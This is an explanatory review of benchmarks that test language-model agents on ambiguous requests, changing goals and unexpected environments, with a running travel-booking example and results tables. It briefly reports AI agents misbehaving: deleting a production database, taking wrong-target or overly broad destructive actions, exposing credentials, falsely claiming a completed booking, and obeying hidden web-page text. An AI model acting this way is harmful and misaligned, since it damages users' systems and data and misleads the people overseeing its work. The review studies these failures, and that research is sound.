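# Testing language models under ambiguity, novelty and changing goals, and whether human-style robustness can be measured

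## What do ambiguity, novelty and changing goals ask of a model?

A language model is a program that produces text. With the right software around it, it can also run searches, fill in forms and edit files, and people then usually call it an agent. Researchers measure how good such systems are using benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. In the usual benchmark task, one message contains everything the model needs, the user doesn't change their mind, and the tools behave normally. Most evaluations still use single-message, fully specified tasks, as Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) point out in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, although real users tend to disclose and revise what they want as they go.

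Some newer tests take one of these conveniences away. The request may leave something open, the user may change the goal partway, or the environment may not work as the model expects. A single errand shows how these problems differ.

### One trip, three difficulties

On a Wednesday in October, a traveller asks an assistant to book a return flight to Lisbon, leaving on Friday the 16th, and a hotel for three nights. The trip must cost at most €900 in total, with no overnight flights. The assistant can search fares, reserve rooms and pay with the traveller's stored card. So far, this is an ordinary benchmark task.

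Suppose the message had instead read "leaving next Friday". On a Wednesday, some people would take this to mean the day after tomorrow, and others the Friday of the following week. The assistant doesn't know which the traveller means. A request like this is ambiguous because the information given has more than one reasonable reading. If the traveller had mentioned no date, the problem would be missing information. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats both as forms of underspecification, where a request doesn't settle what the user wants. It also sorts gaps by whether they concern the goal (should the assistant buy the tickets or only propose an itinerary?), the context (which of two stored cards should it use?) or the constraints (may it spend money without asking again?). Gaps in the constraints are easy to overlook because the assistant can go ahead without filling them.

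In this case, the traveller's goal stays the same and only the assistant's information grows. What the assistant should do depends mostly on how much harm a wrong guess could cause. Looking up fares for both Fridays takes little effort, but before buying a non-refundable ticket, the assistant should make a clarification request, a question to the user for information or permission that the task needs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, similarly advises a model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. When little is at stake, it's often better to state the assumption and carry on, because the traveller can still correct it. If the traveller's calendar settles the date, the assistant shouldn't bother them with a question.

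In the next version the date is clear. The assistant has searched flights to Lisbon and put a hotel room on hold, and the traveller writes: "Actually, make it Porto." This time the intention itself has moved, after the assistant has done work under the old one. Lisbon is now a stale requirement, one that should no longer affect the result. Porto, the 16th, the three nights, the €900 and the ban on overnight flights are the active requirements. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trip+*, a benchmark for travel-planning agents, write this as bookkeeping:

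$$H_t = (H_{t-1} \cup \Delta_t^{+}) \setminus \Delta_t^{-}$$

Here $H_t$ is the set of firm requirements in force at turn $t$ of the conversation, $\Delta_t^{+}$ is what the user has just added, and $\Delta_t^{-}$ is what the user has just revised or cancelled. Everything else stays in force. An assistant can go wrong in two ways. It can book Lisbon despite the change, or it can book Porto but drop the €900 requirement. Chen and colleagues score the two separately, as request fulfillment and intent preservation. The *Model Spec* has a similar rule. A later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority if it contradicts it or makes it irrelevant, but when in doubt, the model should presume that the earlier context still matters.

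Applying the formula is harder than it looks, because changing "Lisbon" to "Porto" affects more than the destination. If the traveller had wanted a hotel near a conference venue in Lisbon, that request no longer applies, even though the traveller never withdrew it, and someone has to release the room on hold. Tack and colleagues also distinguish a revision like this one from a switch, where the user moves on to a different task and carries some details over. For example, a user might find a restaurant and then ask to book a table there.

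In the last version, the request is complete and the traveller doesn't change their mind. The assistant picks a flight and submits the stored card, which has always worked, but the booking site rejects it because it now takes payment only through a link sent by e-mail. The assistant doesn't know that its usual method has stopped working, and it finds out only by acting. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls such a change environmental novelty, meaning that it breaks an assumption behind an otherwise successful strategy but leaves the goal unchanged. In the paper's example, an agent tries to save its output to a folder that it assumes is writable, but the folder is read-only.

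A good response then means recognising evidence that something is wrong, diagnosing which assumption has failed, and revising the plan. An assistant that submits the same card five times has made little progress on these steps. One that decides the card has expired and asks for another has noticed the problem but misdiagnosed it. Whether a change counts as novelty depends on the strategy. An assistant that always paid by e-mailed link would never notice this one. In the most extreme cases, the model has no usual strategy for the environment and must discover the rules from scratch.

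"Find another way" has limits. An agent shouldn't secure the seat by paying with a colleague's card, for example, and sometimes there is no other way. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) describes a test with 500 cases in which a flight, hotel or attraction drops out of an accepted itinerary while the traveller's requirements stay the same. In 125 of them, the conflict concerns a hotel the traveller requires and no valid repair exists, so the agent should report that the itinerary can't be repaired.

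The three conditions can also occur together, and the model isn't told which it is facing. If a payment is refused, the site may have changed, and the model should try another way, or the traveller may have mistyped the card number, and the model should ask. The 153 conversations in *Trip+* include unclear requests, changing needs and disruptions such as bad weather and closures. At every turn, the agent has to choose whether to produce a plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution exists.

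### Typos, rewording and attacks

Researchers have long tested language systems for "robustness" in a different sense. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed invariance tests, which make a change that shouldn't matter and check that the output stays the same. For example, a program that classifies customers' messages to an airline as happy or unhappy should give the same answer if two neighbouring letters are swapped, as in "fligth" for "flight". Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, extend the idea to capitalisation, sentence structure, casual style and Singaporean English. Such changes give the model no reason to change its answer, so it should ignore them.

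Both projects also contain edits that do change the right answer. For example, adding "not" to a film review can turn praise into criticism, which changes the correct label. These edits seem closer to the change from Lisbon to Porto, but the model processes the original and edited texts as separate inputs, so it has no earlier answer to abandon or earlier requirements to carry forward.

Deliberate attacks can look even more like a real change of goal. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the assistant to make it Porto. The words could match the traveller's own message exactly, but the right result is still Lisbon because the traveller didn't write them. Under the *Model Spec*, text in web pages and tool outputs has no authority by default. An assistant that obeyed every change of plan would do well in a test of goal changes but be unsafe on the open web.

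### The parts of a test

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Singh and colleagues write it as a triple $(I, E, G)$ of an instruction, an environment and a grader, which decides whether the result is correct. This notation helps distinguish the three conditions. Underspecification removes information, usually from $I$, and leaves $G$ unchanged. A goal change spreads $I$ over several messages, and $G$ must check the requirements that are active at the end. Novelty replaces $E$ with a modified $E'$ and leaves $I$ and $G$ unchanged.

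Unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as required, are often enough to grade code. For more open-ended work, a second language model may apply a written rubric. An agent can say it has reserved a flight when it hasn't, so the grader should check the booking itself. Anthropic notes that the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test that includes an airline desk, compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking a rule, for instance by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Huang and colleagues therefore grade task completion and compliance with the task's constraints separately,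 and count a run as a success only if it passes both.

Ambiguity makes tasks harder to grade. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task, and that the description should make clear everything the grader checks. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions for their simulated customers until only one outcome was possible. A test of underspecification deliberately departs from this advice. It tests the agent's judgement only if the agent can find out what was meant, for example from a user who answers questions or a clue in the environment. Otherwise, a grader that accepts only the 16th penalises a reasonable reading of "next Friday". Huang and colleagues hold agents even to restrictions that nobody has disclosed, so a low compliance score in that condition measures the effect of the missing information and doesn't always show a mistake by the agent.

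The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and manages its memory. A score always reflects the model and harness together. If the harness has trimmed the conversation by the time the traveller writes "make it Porto", the €900 limit may no longer be in the model's context, and even a highly capable model could not then apply it.

The test also needs someone to answer the question about the date and announce the change to Porto. In most large tests this is a user simulator, a program that plays the user and is often a language model itself. Yao and colleagues gave theirs a private instruction with the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026) a simulated traveller has private preferences for a trip, and in five added tasks the traveller can revise a requirement along the way. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive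 Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of six simulators against 351 real sessions, in which measures of the simulated users as a group could miss an individual one that pursued the wrong goal or ignored a constraint. If a simulated traveller forgets the €900 limit, an assistant that also ignores it can still appear to do well.

We can't conclude much from a low score on "next Friday" alone, because the assistant may just be bad at booking flights. Researchers therefore use a paired design, running the same task with and without the difficulty so that they can attribute the difference in scores to it. Huang and colleagues wrote one complete version and six underspecified versions of each of 48 tasks. Singh and colleagues keep a modified environment only if the original reference solution now fails there and an adapted one succeeds, which rules out changes that don't matter and changes that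 make the task impossible. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests goal changes by replacing exactly one requirement and keeping the rest. It also compares the conversations with single-message controls, which matter because a long conversation might lower scores even if nobody changed their mind.

### Counting successes over several runs

The same model on the same task may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday, so testers run each task several times. The plainest summary is pass@1, the average chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues proposed for work where reliability matters, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If a task has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimates are

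$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. Huang and colleagues give a contrast that shows why the choice matters. Put into numbers, with two assistants, three booking tasks and three runs of each, it looks like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
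| Assistant A | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Assistant B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The two assistants are equally good on average, but Assistant A succeeds at every task some of the time, while Assistant B succeeds at only one task but does so every time. Pass@k suits work where a checker can discard failed attempts, such as code with unit tests. A traveller can't discard a wrong ticket they have already paid for, so pass^k is more relevant there. Guessing also inflates pass@k. An assistant that picks one of the two Fridays at random will eventually pick the right one, so its pass@k rises with more attempts even if it never asks which Friday the traveller meant.

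### Succeeding and updating

These numbers measure whether the model succeeds, not whether it updates as a person would. Suppose two assistants each book a flight to Lisbon after the site refuses the card. One takes the error as a sign that the site has changed, pays through the e-mailed link, and uses the link straight away when it books a hotel on the same site. The other tries a fixed list of payment methods in order until one works, then starts again with the refused card when it books the hotel. Both get the same grade because they leave the database in the same final state.

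Anthropic recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, since agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't foresee. This works for checking whether the booking exists, but it doesn't show how the agent made it. When Singh and colleagues build their tasks, they inspect successful runs turn by turn to check that the agent encountered the change and adapted to it. Even then, the agent may not have adapted as people do, whether that means with similar scores, similar mistakes or a similar process. To find out, researchers need a record of the steps and a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same test.

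## What do models do when the task leaves something out?

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), an early test of underspecified requests, included a human baseline. People and models labeled short sentences X or Y. Suppose "The hawk is in the canyon" is an X and "The director is in the museum" is a Y. X might mean that the sentence mentions an animal, or that it mentions an outdoor place. "The hiker is in the meadow" would be an X only under the second rule, because a hiker is a person but a meadow is outdoors.

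The benchmark, AmbiBench, has six classification tasks of this kind, paired so that two different features could always decide a sentence's label. In the complete version, the instruction names the feature that matters. In the incomplete version, the words "category withheld" replace its name. The right answer is the same in both, even though nobody could work it out from the incomplete version. People and many of the models scored about 50% on the incomplete version, which is what guessing gives, but people were right every time on a task where the hidden feature was a negation such as "is not". They may find a negation the most obvious thing to sort by, in which case their default guess happened to match the designers' choice.

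When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on all but one task, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large models trained on human feedback, meaning examples and ratings supplied by people. Neither size nor feedback training was enough on its own. The original davinci, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) but no feedback training, did poorly, and so did smaller models with feedback training. In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues withheld the feature but showed 20 sentences one at a time, revealing the right label after each, and text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people. Feedback training lowered accuracy in models the size of curie, which is smaller than davinci, but raised it dramatically in models the size of davinci.

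This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size or feedback training, because OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of its feedback-trained models, which may also have seen different data. In a follow-up, Tamkin and colleagues trained the original davinci further on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the tasks, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the two tasks it hadn't seen. Training on similar examples without the ambiguity brought no improvement. Practice at resolving ambiguity may therefore have been the useful part of the feedback data.

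The human data has limits too. The two instruction tests had 51 and 33 participants, who saw one prompt each, and the test with 20 sentences had 96 participants. They were all online contractors who may have got tired or distracted, and Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the models superhuman.

Newer comparisons with people use somewhat richer settings. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), participants had to work out which gem their partner wanted from an instruction such as "Can you go get the red key?" GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, given worked examples of the reasoning, performed comparably with people, while Gemma-3-27B did worse. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) compares three models with people on building instructions that leave details open. When the speaker relied on context to fill such gaps, the models filled them as intended in 88.8% to 98% of cases. With a more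 literal speaker, both models and people were less certain about the underspecified instructions. Some people kept the contextual reading with less confidence, while others began to vary their answers at random.

In simple settings, some models have matched people at guessing what an instruction means since about 2022. A model that guesses wrong in these tests only loses a point, but an agent with tools can act on its guess before anyone notices.

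### Taking information out of a working task

Huang and colleagues started with tasks that agents can usually do when the request is complete. They adapted 28 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 20 from Harness-Bench, a benchmark for comparing harnesses. Each AM-Bench task has six incomplete variants, which cover the goal, the context and the constraints. Each variant removes one of these or makes it ambiguous, and keeps the other two as close to the original as possible.

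In the full version of one task, the model must count the lines in a file and submit the count as a single integer. The variant with an ambiguous goal reads: "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." A line count would be suitable, but so would a paragraph about the contents. The variant with a missing goal gives the file's location and a list of prohibitions, but no request. The expected answer is the line count in all three versions.

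Context can also be made ambiguous or left out. A complete request for a sales report includes an instruction to use only the authoritative source. The ambiguous variant instead includes an instruction to work out the appropriate context from the available sources. The variant with missing context omits the guidance on sources, the name of the submission tool and the output location.

A tool's name or description can reveal what the request leaves out, so Huang and colleagues checked those as well, but some clues remained. In the sales task, every version includes a tool whose name indicates that it reads the "primary data". GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models tested, drafted the variants, and the researchers then reviewed them. They ran each model in each of four harnesses three times on every version of every task, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Nobody replied when an agent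 asked a question.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success (both) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
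| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. The agents rarely broke a rule in these runs. They mostly failed to finish, sometimes because they had stopped to ask. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. When the goal was missing, 112 of its 141 runs ended unfinished but compliant, and in 55 of those the agent had asked for information. Asking is the right response to a request that doesn't contain a task, so low completion here doesn't show that the agent is incompetent. The other 57 runs are more worrying because the agent neither finished nor asked.

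Gaps in the context added about 66,600 tokens per run (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes), plausibly because agents searched through possible sources. With GLM-5.3 in Codex, agents consulted irrelevant material in 75.3% of runs when the context was ambiguous, compared with 1.2% when it was complete. The extra token use distinguishes context gaps from other gaps, but context gaps also cut completion by 51.3 points, almost as much as gaps in the goal did.

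Gaps in the constraints, by contrast, lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. A user who looked only at the finished work would have little reason to suspect a problem. When the constraint was missing altogether, every completed run broke a restriction, even though agents completed slightly more tasks than they did with the full request.

### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

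None of the 2,880 runs with a missing constraint succeeded, but the agents may not be to blame. In one task, the agent must find three slots for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool that exports the packet carries a warning that it exposes credentials and isn't needed. In the ambiguous version, the request forbids only clearly secret material, and the tool's description presents the packet as something used to complete the submission. The version with the missing constraint drops both the prohibition and the warning, and its request includes the sentence "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that opens the packet is doing what the user suggested, but the grader marks it as non-compliant.

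The sentence does more than leave information out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it encourages agents to check such material, and their instructions for drafting the variants allowed this. When a task is written this way, the compliance score partly reflects how misleading the request is.

The violation is arguably still worth counting, because the credentials leak whether or not anyone mentioned them, and a company that deploys an agent wants to know how often this happens. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where a coding agent reportedly working on a task meant for the staging environment (a separate setup for trying out changes) deleted the production database and its backups. The instruction didn't enforce the boundary between staging and production, but that would be a poor excuse for an engineer who did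 the same.

The opposing view is that an agent should fail a test only for ignoring something it could have known. Suppose the traveller with the €900 budget never mentions it, and the assistant books a trip for €1,000. The assistant has exceeded the intended limit, but it hasn't made a mistake. If it booked a trip for €9,000, most people would say it should have checked first. The traveller gives no budget in either case, so the verdict depends on what people would generally expect.

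*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) builds this distinction into its scoring. It also tests agents on unstated restrictions, but only those that an agent can discover by exploring the environment and that two independent experts agree reflect shared expectations. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files without backups, and the agent can check whether a backup exists. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every criterion in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That figure doesn't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

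It seems fair to blame agents only for breaking constraints they could have discovered, and by that standard the 0% in AM-Bench is weak evidence about their judgement. The result for ambiguous constraints is better evidence. In the meeting task, for instance, the ambiguous request still bans secret material in general terms. Agents complied in fewer than half of the runs with ambiguous constraints, though the tool descriptions may have misled them here too. People might also have opened the packet, and Huang and colleagues report no human baseline, so we can't tell how much of the problem is specific to models.

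### Acting on the wrong object

Ji and colleagues test gaps that an agent has a better chance of noticing. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. If a user asks an agent to delete "the old one" and several code branches fit that description, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means.

Ji and colleagues wrote a complete request for each of 69 tasks, then varied the clarity of the action (four levels), the precision of the object (four levels), and the "blast radius", or how far the damage from a mistake would spread (two levels). This gives 32 wordings per task and 2,208 requests in total. The environment and the intended action stay the same throughout. A program compares the state of the environment before and after the run to check for two kinds of violation. A wrong-target action affects something other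 than the intended object. An out-of-scope action is broader or more destructive than the task requires, which can happen even when the agent has found the right object.

Across five combinations of model and harness, agents committed at least one violation in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Ji and colleagues emphasise a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which is useful for judging the quality of actions but leaves out the many runs in which the agent did not act.

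Vagueness about the object reduced performance the most. When the request identified the object uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were both correct and safe. With the vaguest description, only 8.6% were, and agents acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the share of correct and safe runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents can apparently recover from vague wording if only one object fits the request.

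Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). This is hard to explain as a reasonable guess about what the user wants. The requests contained cues about the stakes, and an agent should be more careful when a wrong guess can't be undone, even when its guess is probably right.

Some of the overreach had other causes, since agents went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted even when the request named the object precisely. Out-of-scope actions were also more common on two of the nine types of system that the tasks cover. They occurred in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring and 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven. Changing a shared routing rule, for example, can affect far more than the one service the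 user mentioned.

The scoring here can also be disputed, because each task has only one intended action. Ji and colleagues accept that an agent may occasionally take a defensible alternative and get no credit. They also switched off the prompts that normally let a person approve each action, so the results describe fully autonomous use. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and stronger models might do better.

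### Rankings on complete and incomplete tasks

In AM-Bench, the ranking of agents changed when requests were incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth out of five when Huang and colleagues averaged the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last on complete tasks and first when the goal was missing.

The change in rank overstates how much the two models' relative scores changed. They were nearly level on complete tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 84% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Flash in about 82%. On incomplete tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash led more clearly, with 24.8% against 17.0%. But both models' success rates fell by more than two-thirds, and a buyer should probably worry more about that than about which model came first.

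Rankings also depended on the measure. When the constraint was ambiguous, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower because it broke more restrictions. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was more likely to succeed at least once in three runs, while GLM-5.3 was slightly more likely to succeed in all three.

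Success also depends on the harness, and the effect varies by model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete tasks by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate of any model-harness pair, at 30.6%.

These rankings are also biased against agents that ask questions. Nobody answered the questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually scored the same as one that gave up. NullClaw was the most exposed to this bias because its agents asked in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

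### What answers might recover

Huang and colleagues try to correct for the missing replies with an estimate. Whenever an agent asked for information, they replace the result of that run with the agent's average result on the complete task:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F, \qquad g = E[J^{\text{clar}} - J] = E[C(F - J)]$$

$C$ is 1 if the model asks for clarification at least once in the run and 0 otherwise. $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not. $F$ is the success rate over the three runs of the complete task with the same model and harness. $J^{\text{clar}}$ is the estimated result if someone had answered, $E$ is the average over runs, and $g$ is the estimated gain in the success rate.

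Suppose an agent succeeds in two of its three runs on the complete task. If it asks a question during a run on the incomplete task, gets no reply and fails, that run contributes 2/3 − 0 = 2/3 to the average. If it asks but guesses correctly without a reply, the run contributes 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. A run without a question contributes nothing, even if the agent fails. The total gain therefore depends on how often agents ask and how much better they do with complete information.

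| Version of the task | Runs with a question | Average F − J in those runs (points) | Gain g (points) | Success, observed and estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 50.3 | 6.6 | 25.0% → 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 75.5 | 24.1 | 12.5% → 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 56.2 | 6.6 | 27.8% → 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 61.9 | 9.6 | 19.4% → 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8% | 53.6 | 3.1 | 33.7% → 36.8% |
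| Constraint missing | 4.9% | 64.8 | 3.2 | 0.0% → 3.2% |

The correction raises scores most when the goal is missing, because agents ask many more questions in that case. This reverses the earlier finding that agents do worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one. The correction also moves NullClaw from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. The order of the models stays the same, so unanswered questions don't explain why the two GPT models fell behind.

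The estimate generously assumes that the reply restores everything the request left out and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. A user who answers "Which company should I look up?" will probably name the company without also listing the files the agent mustn't open. The estimate also doesn't count any violation the agent committed before it asked, and it ignores the time and effort the exchange takes, which matter for deciding when a question is worth asking. But $g$ covers only the questions that agents asked, so better-chosen questions could achieve more.

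Missing constraints show this most clearly. Agents asked a question in only 4.9% of runs, though those runs had an average of 64.8 points to gain. Weighted by how likely the agent was to succeed with complete information, those questions covered 4.2% of the failures that complete information might have prevented. An agent that doesn't suspect a restriction has no reason to ask about one. Ji and colleagues found a related pattern in UnderSpecBench, where agents asked more often as the object became less clear, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage. They suggest that seeing several candidates gives the agent a concrete question to ask, whereas danger alone doesn't identify a particular missing fact.

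The software around the model also affects how often it asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action, though they didn't test this separately. Agents get no replies in either benchmark, so neither can show what they would do with the answers. In the LHAW benchmark, agents do get replies, through a tool for questioning the user during long tasks.

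## How can a test tell whether a model asks the right question at the right time?

When agents get replies, as they do in LHAW, researchers can measure what a question achieved. To judge whether the agent should have asked it, they also need to know how well the agent could have done without asking, and what the interruption cost. Decision theory combines these in one rule. Asking pays when

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)\mid r]\Big] - c \;>\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

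Here $V(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$, $r$ is the user's reply, and $c$ is the penalty for asking, which includes the user's time and the delay. The left side averages over the replies the user might give, with the agent choosing its best action after each one. The right side is the expected value of the best action if the agent acts now.

Suppose the traveller wants to leave "next Friday", and the assistant gives one reading a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Acting on the right reading is worth 1, and a clear reply would let the assistant do that every time. If the ticket is non-refundable and a wrong purchase is worth −1, buying on the likelier reading has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The assistant should therefore ask if asking takes away less than 0.6 in value. If the traveller only wants a list of fares, a wrong list might still be worth 0.5, because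 some of it is useful. Guessing then has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so the assistant should ask only if asking takes away less than 0.15.

Doing nothing also counts as an action, and it is worth 0. If a wrong purchase were scored −5, guessing would be worth −0.8, so without a reply the assistant should leave the ticket alone. Asking would then be worthwhile at any penalty below 1. A vague question is less useful. If it gets a useful reply only half the time, the break-even penalty for asking about the original ticket falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

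The number of questions a model asks is a bad score because it ignores all of this. Suppose an assistant has 50 tickets to buy and 50 lists to make, with the values above and a penalty of 0.3 for each question.

| Policy | Questions | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before buying | 50 | 77.5 |
| Ask only before listing fares | 50 | 55.0 |
| Always ask | 100 | 70.0 |
| Never ask | 0 | 62.5 |

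The first two policies produce the same number of questions, so counting questions can't reveal the second policy's mistakes. It asks too often on the lists, where a reply is worth less than the penalty for asking, and too rarely on the tickets, where a reply is worth more than the penalty. As a result, it does worse than never asking.

### Noticing the gap, choosing the question, using the answer

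An agent has to notice that something is missing, ask about the right thing and then use the reply. If it managed these steps in 80%, 70% and 90% of cases, it would complete all three only about half the time, and you couldn't tell from its final success rate which step had failed. AM-Bench's estimate of how much asking could recover assumed that the reply was perfect and that the agent used it perfectly.

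Researchers can test whether an agent notices missing information by comparing how often it asks when the information is missing and when it is provided. But a test shouldn't reward a question after every ambiguous request, because some don't need one. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous instructions for a kitchen robot, and sorts the ambiguous ones by what the robot should do. If the user wants coffee in "a mug" and the kitchen has a glass mug and a ceramic one, the robot should ask, because it can't know which the user prefers. It shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

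To score whether an agent asks the right question, researchers need to know which fact is missing or measure how much the reply helps. To score how well it uses the answer, they can compare its success after the reply with its success when it has the same fact from the start.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) isolates the choice of question by removing exactly one necessary fact from each problem. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must find how many are left. The number left is $y = x_0 - x_1$, where $x_0$ is the number she started with and $x_1 = 1$ is the number she ate. Asking for $x_0$ settles the answer, while asking for $x_1$ wastes a question because its value is already known. The model picks from a list of questions that also includes the option of asking nothing. The benchmark covers school mathematics, logic problems about an imaginary person's traits,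 and planning problems in which part of the starting arrangement of some blocks is hidden.

OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question in 91.3% of the mathematical word problems, but in only 49.9% of the logic problems and 42.3% of the planning problems. The best planning score was 47.3%, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The logic problems had an average of 38 options and the planning problems 46, but a simple search program that looked up to ten steps deep still got 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning. In planning, models also tended not to choose "not sure" when they had that option.

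A model might fail to ask the right question because it can't solve the underlying problem. To check this, Li, Kim and Wang restored the missing fact, had the models solve the complete problems, and rescored each model's questions only on the problems it had solved. On planning problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 33.4%, so part of the difficulty was the reasoning. On logic problems, accuracy hardly changed. Li, Kim and Wang conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to find the right question about it.

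The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing would often be enough for a problem to count as solved. Each complete problem has a true-or-false answer, and a model had to get only one of several completed versions right. For GPT-4o, the filter removed none of the 1,150 problems, so it couldn't have changed the model's score. The planning result is more convincing, because GPT-4o still chose the wrong question in two-thirds of the problems for which it had found a valid plan. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

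### Asking during long tasks

In QuestBench, asking carries no penalty and gets no reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence on tasks that can take an agent dozens or hundreds of actions. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools, SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real code, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm. A language model split each request into pieces of information and rated how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it. *LHAW* prioritized removing the pieces with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability). This product resembles the value of asking, since a reply is worth little if the agent would have guessed right or if a wrong guess does little harm.

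Pu and colleagues then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on what was left. They called a variant outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the outcomes varied, and benign if agents reliably filled the gap themselves. An LLM judge removed variants where the deletion had created a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which gives an agent no reason to ask. The 285 variants they kept include benign ones, where a question is mostly wasted.

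Agents could question a simulated user that had the missing details. It answered questions about those details and told agents to use their best judgement on everything else. The results below show how often each model asked, and its pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) without and with the user.

| Benchmark | Model | Runs with a question | Pass@3 without → with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
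| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% → 91% |
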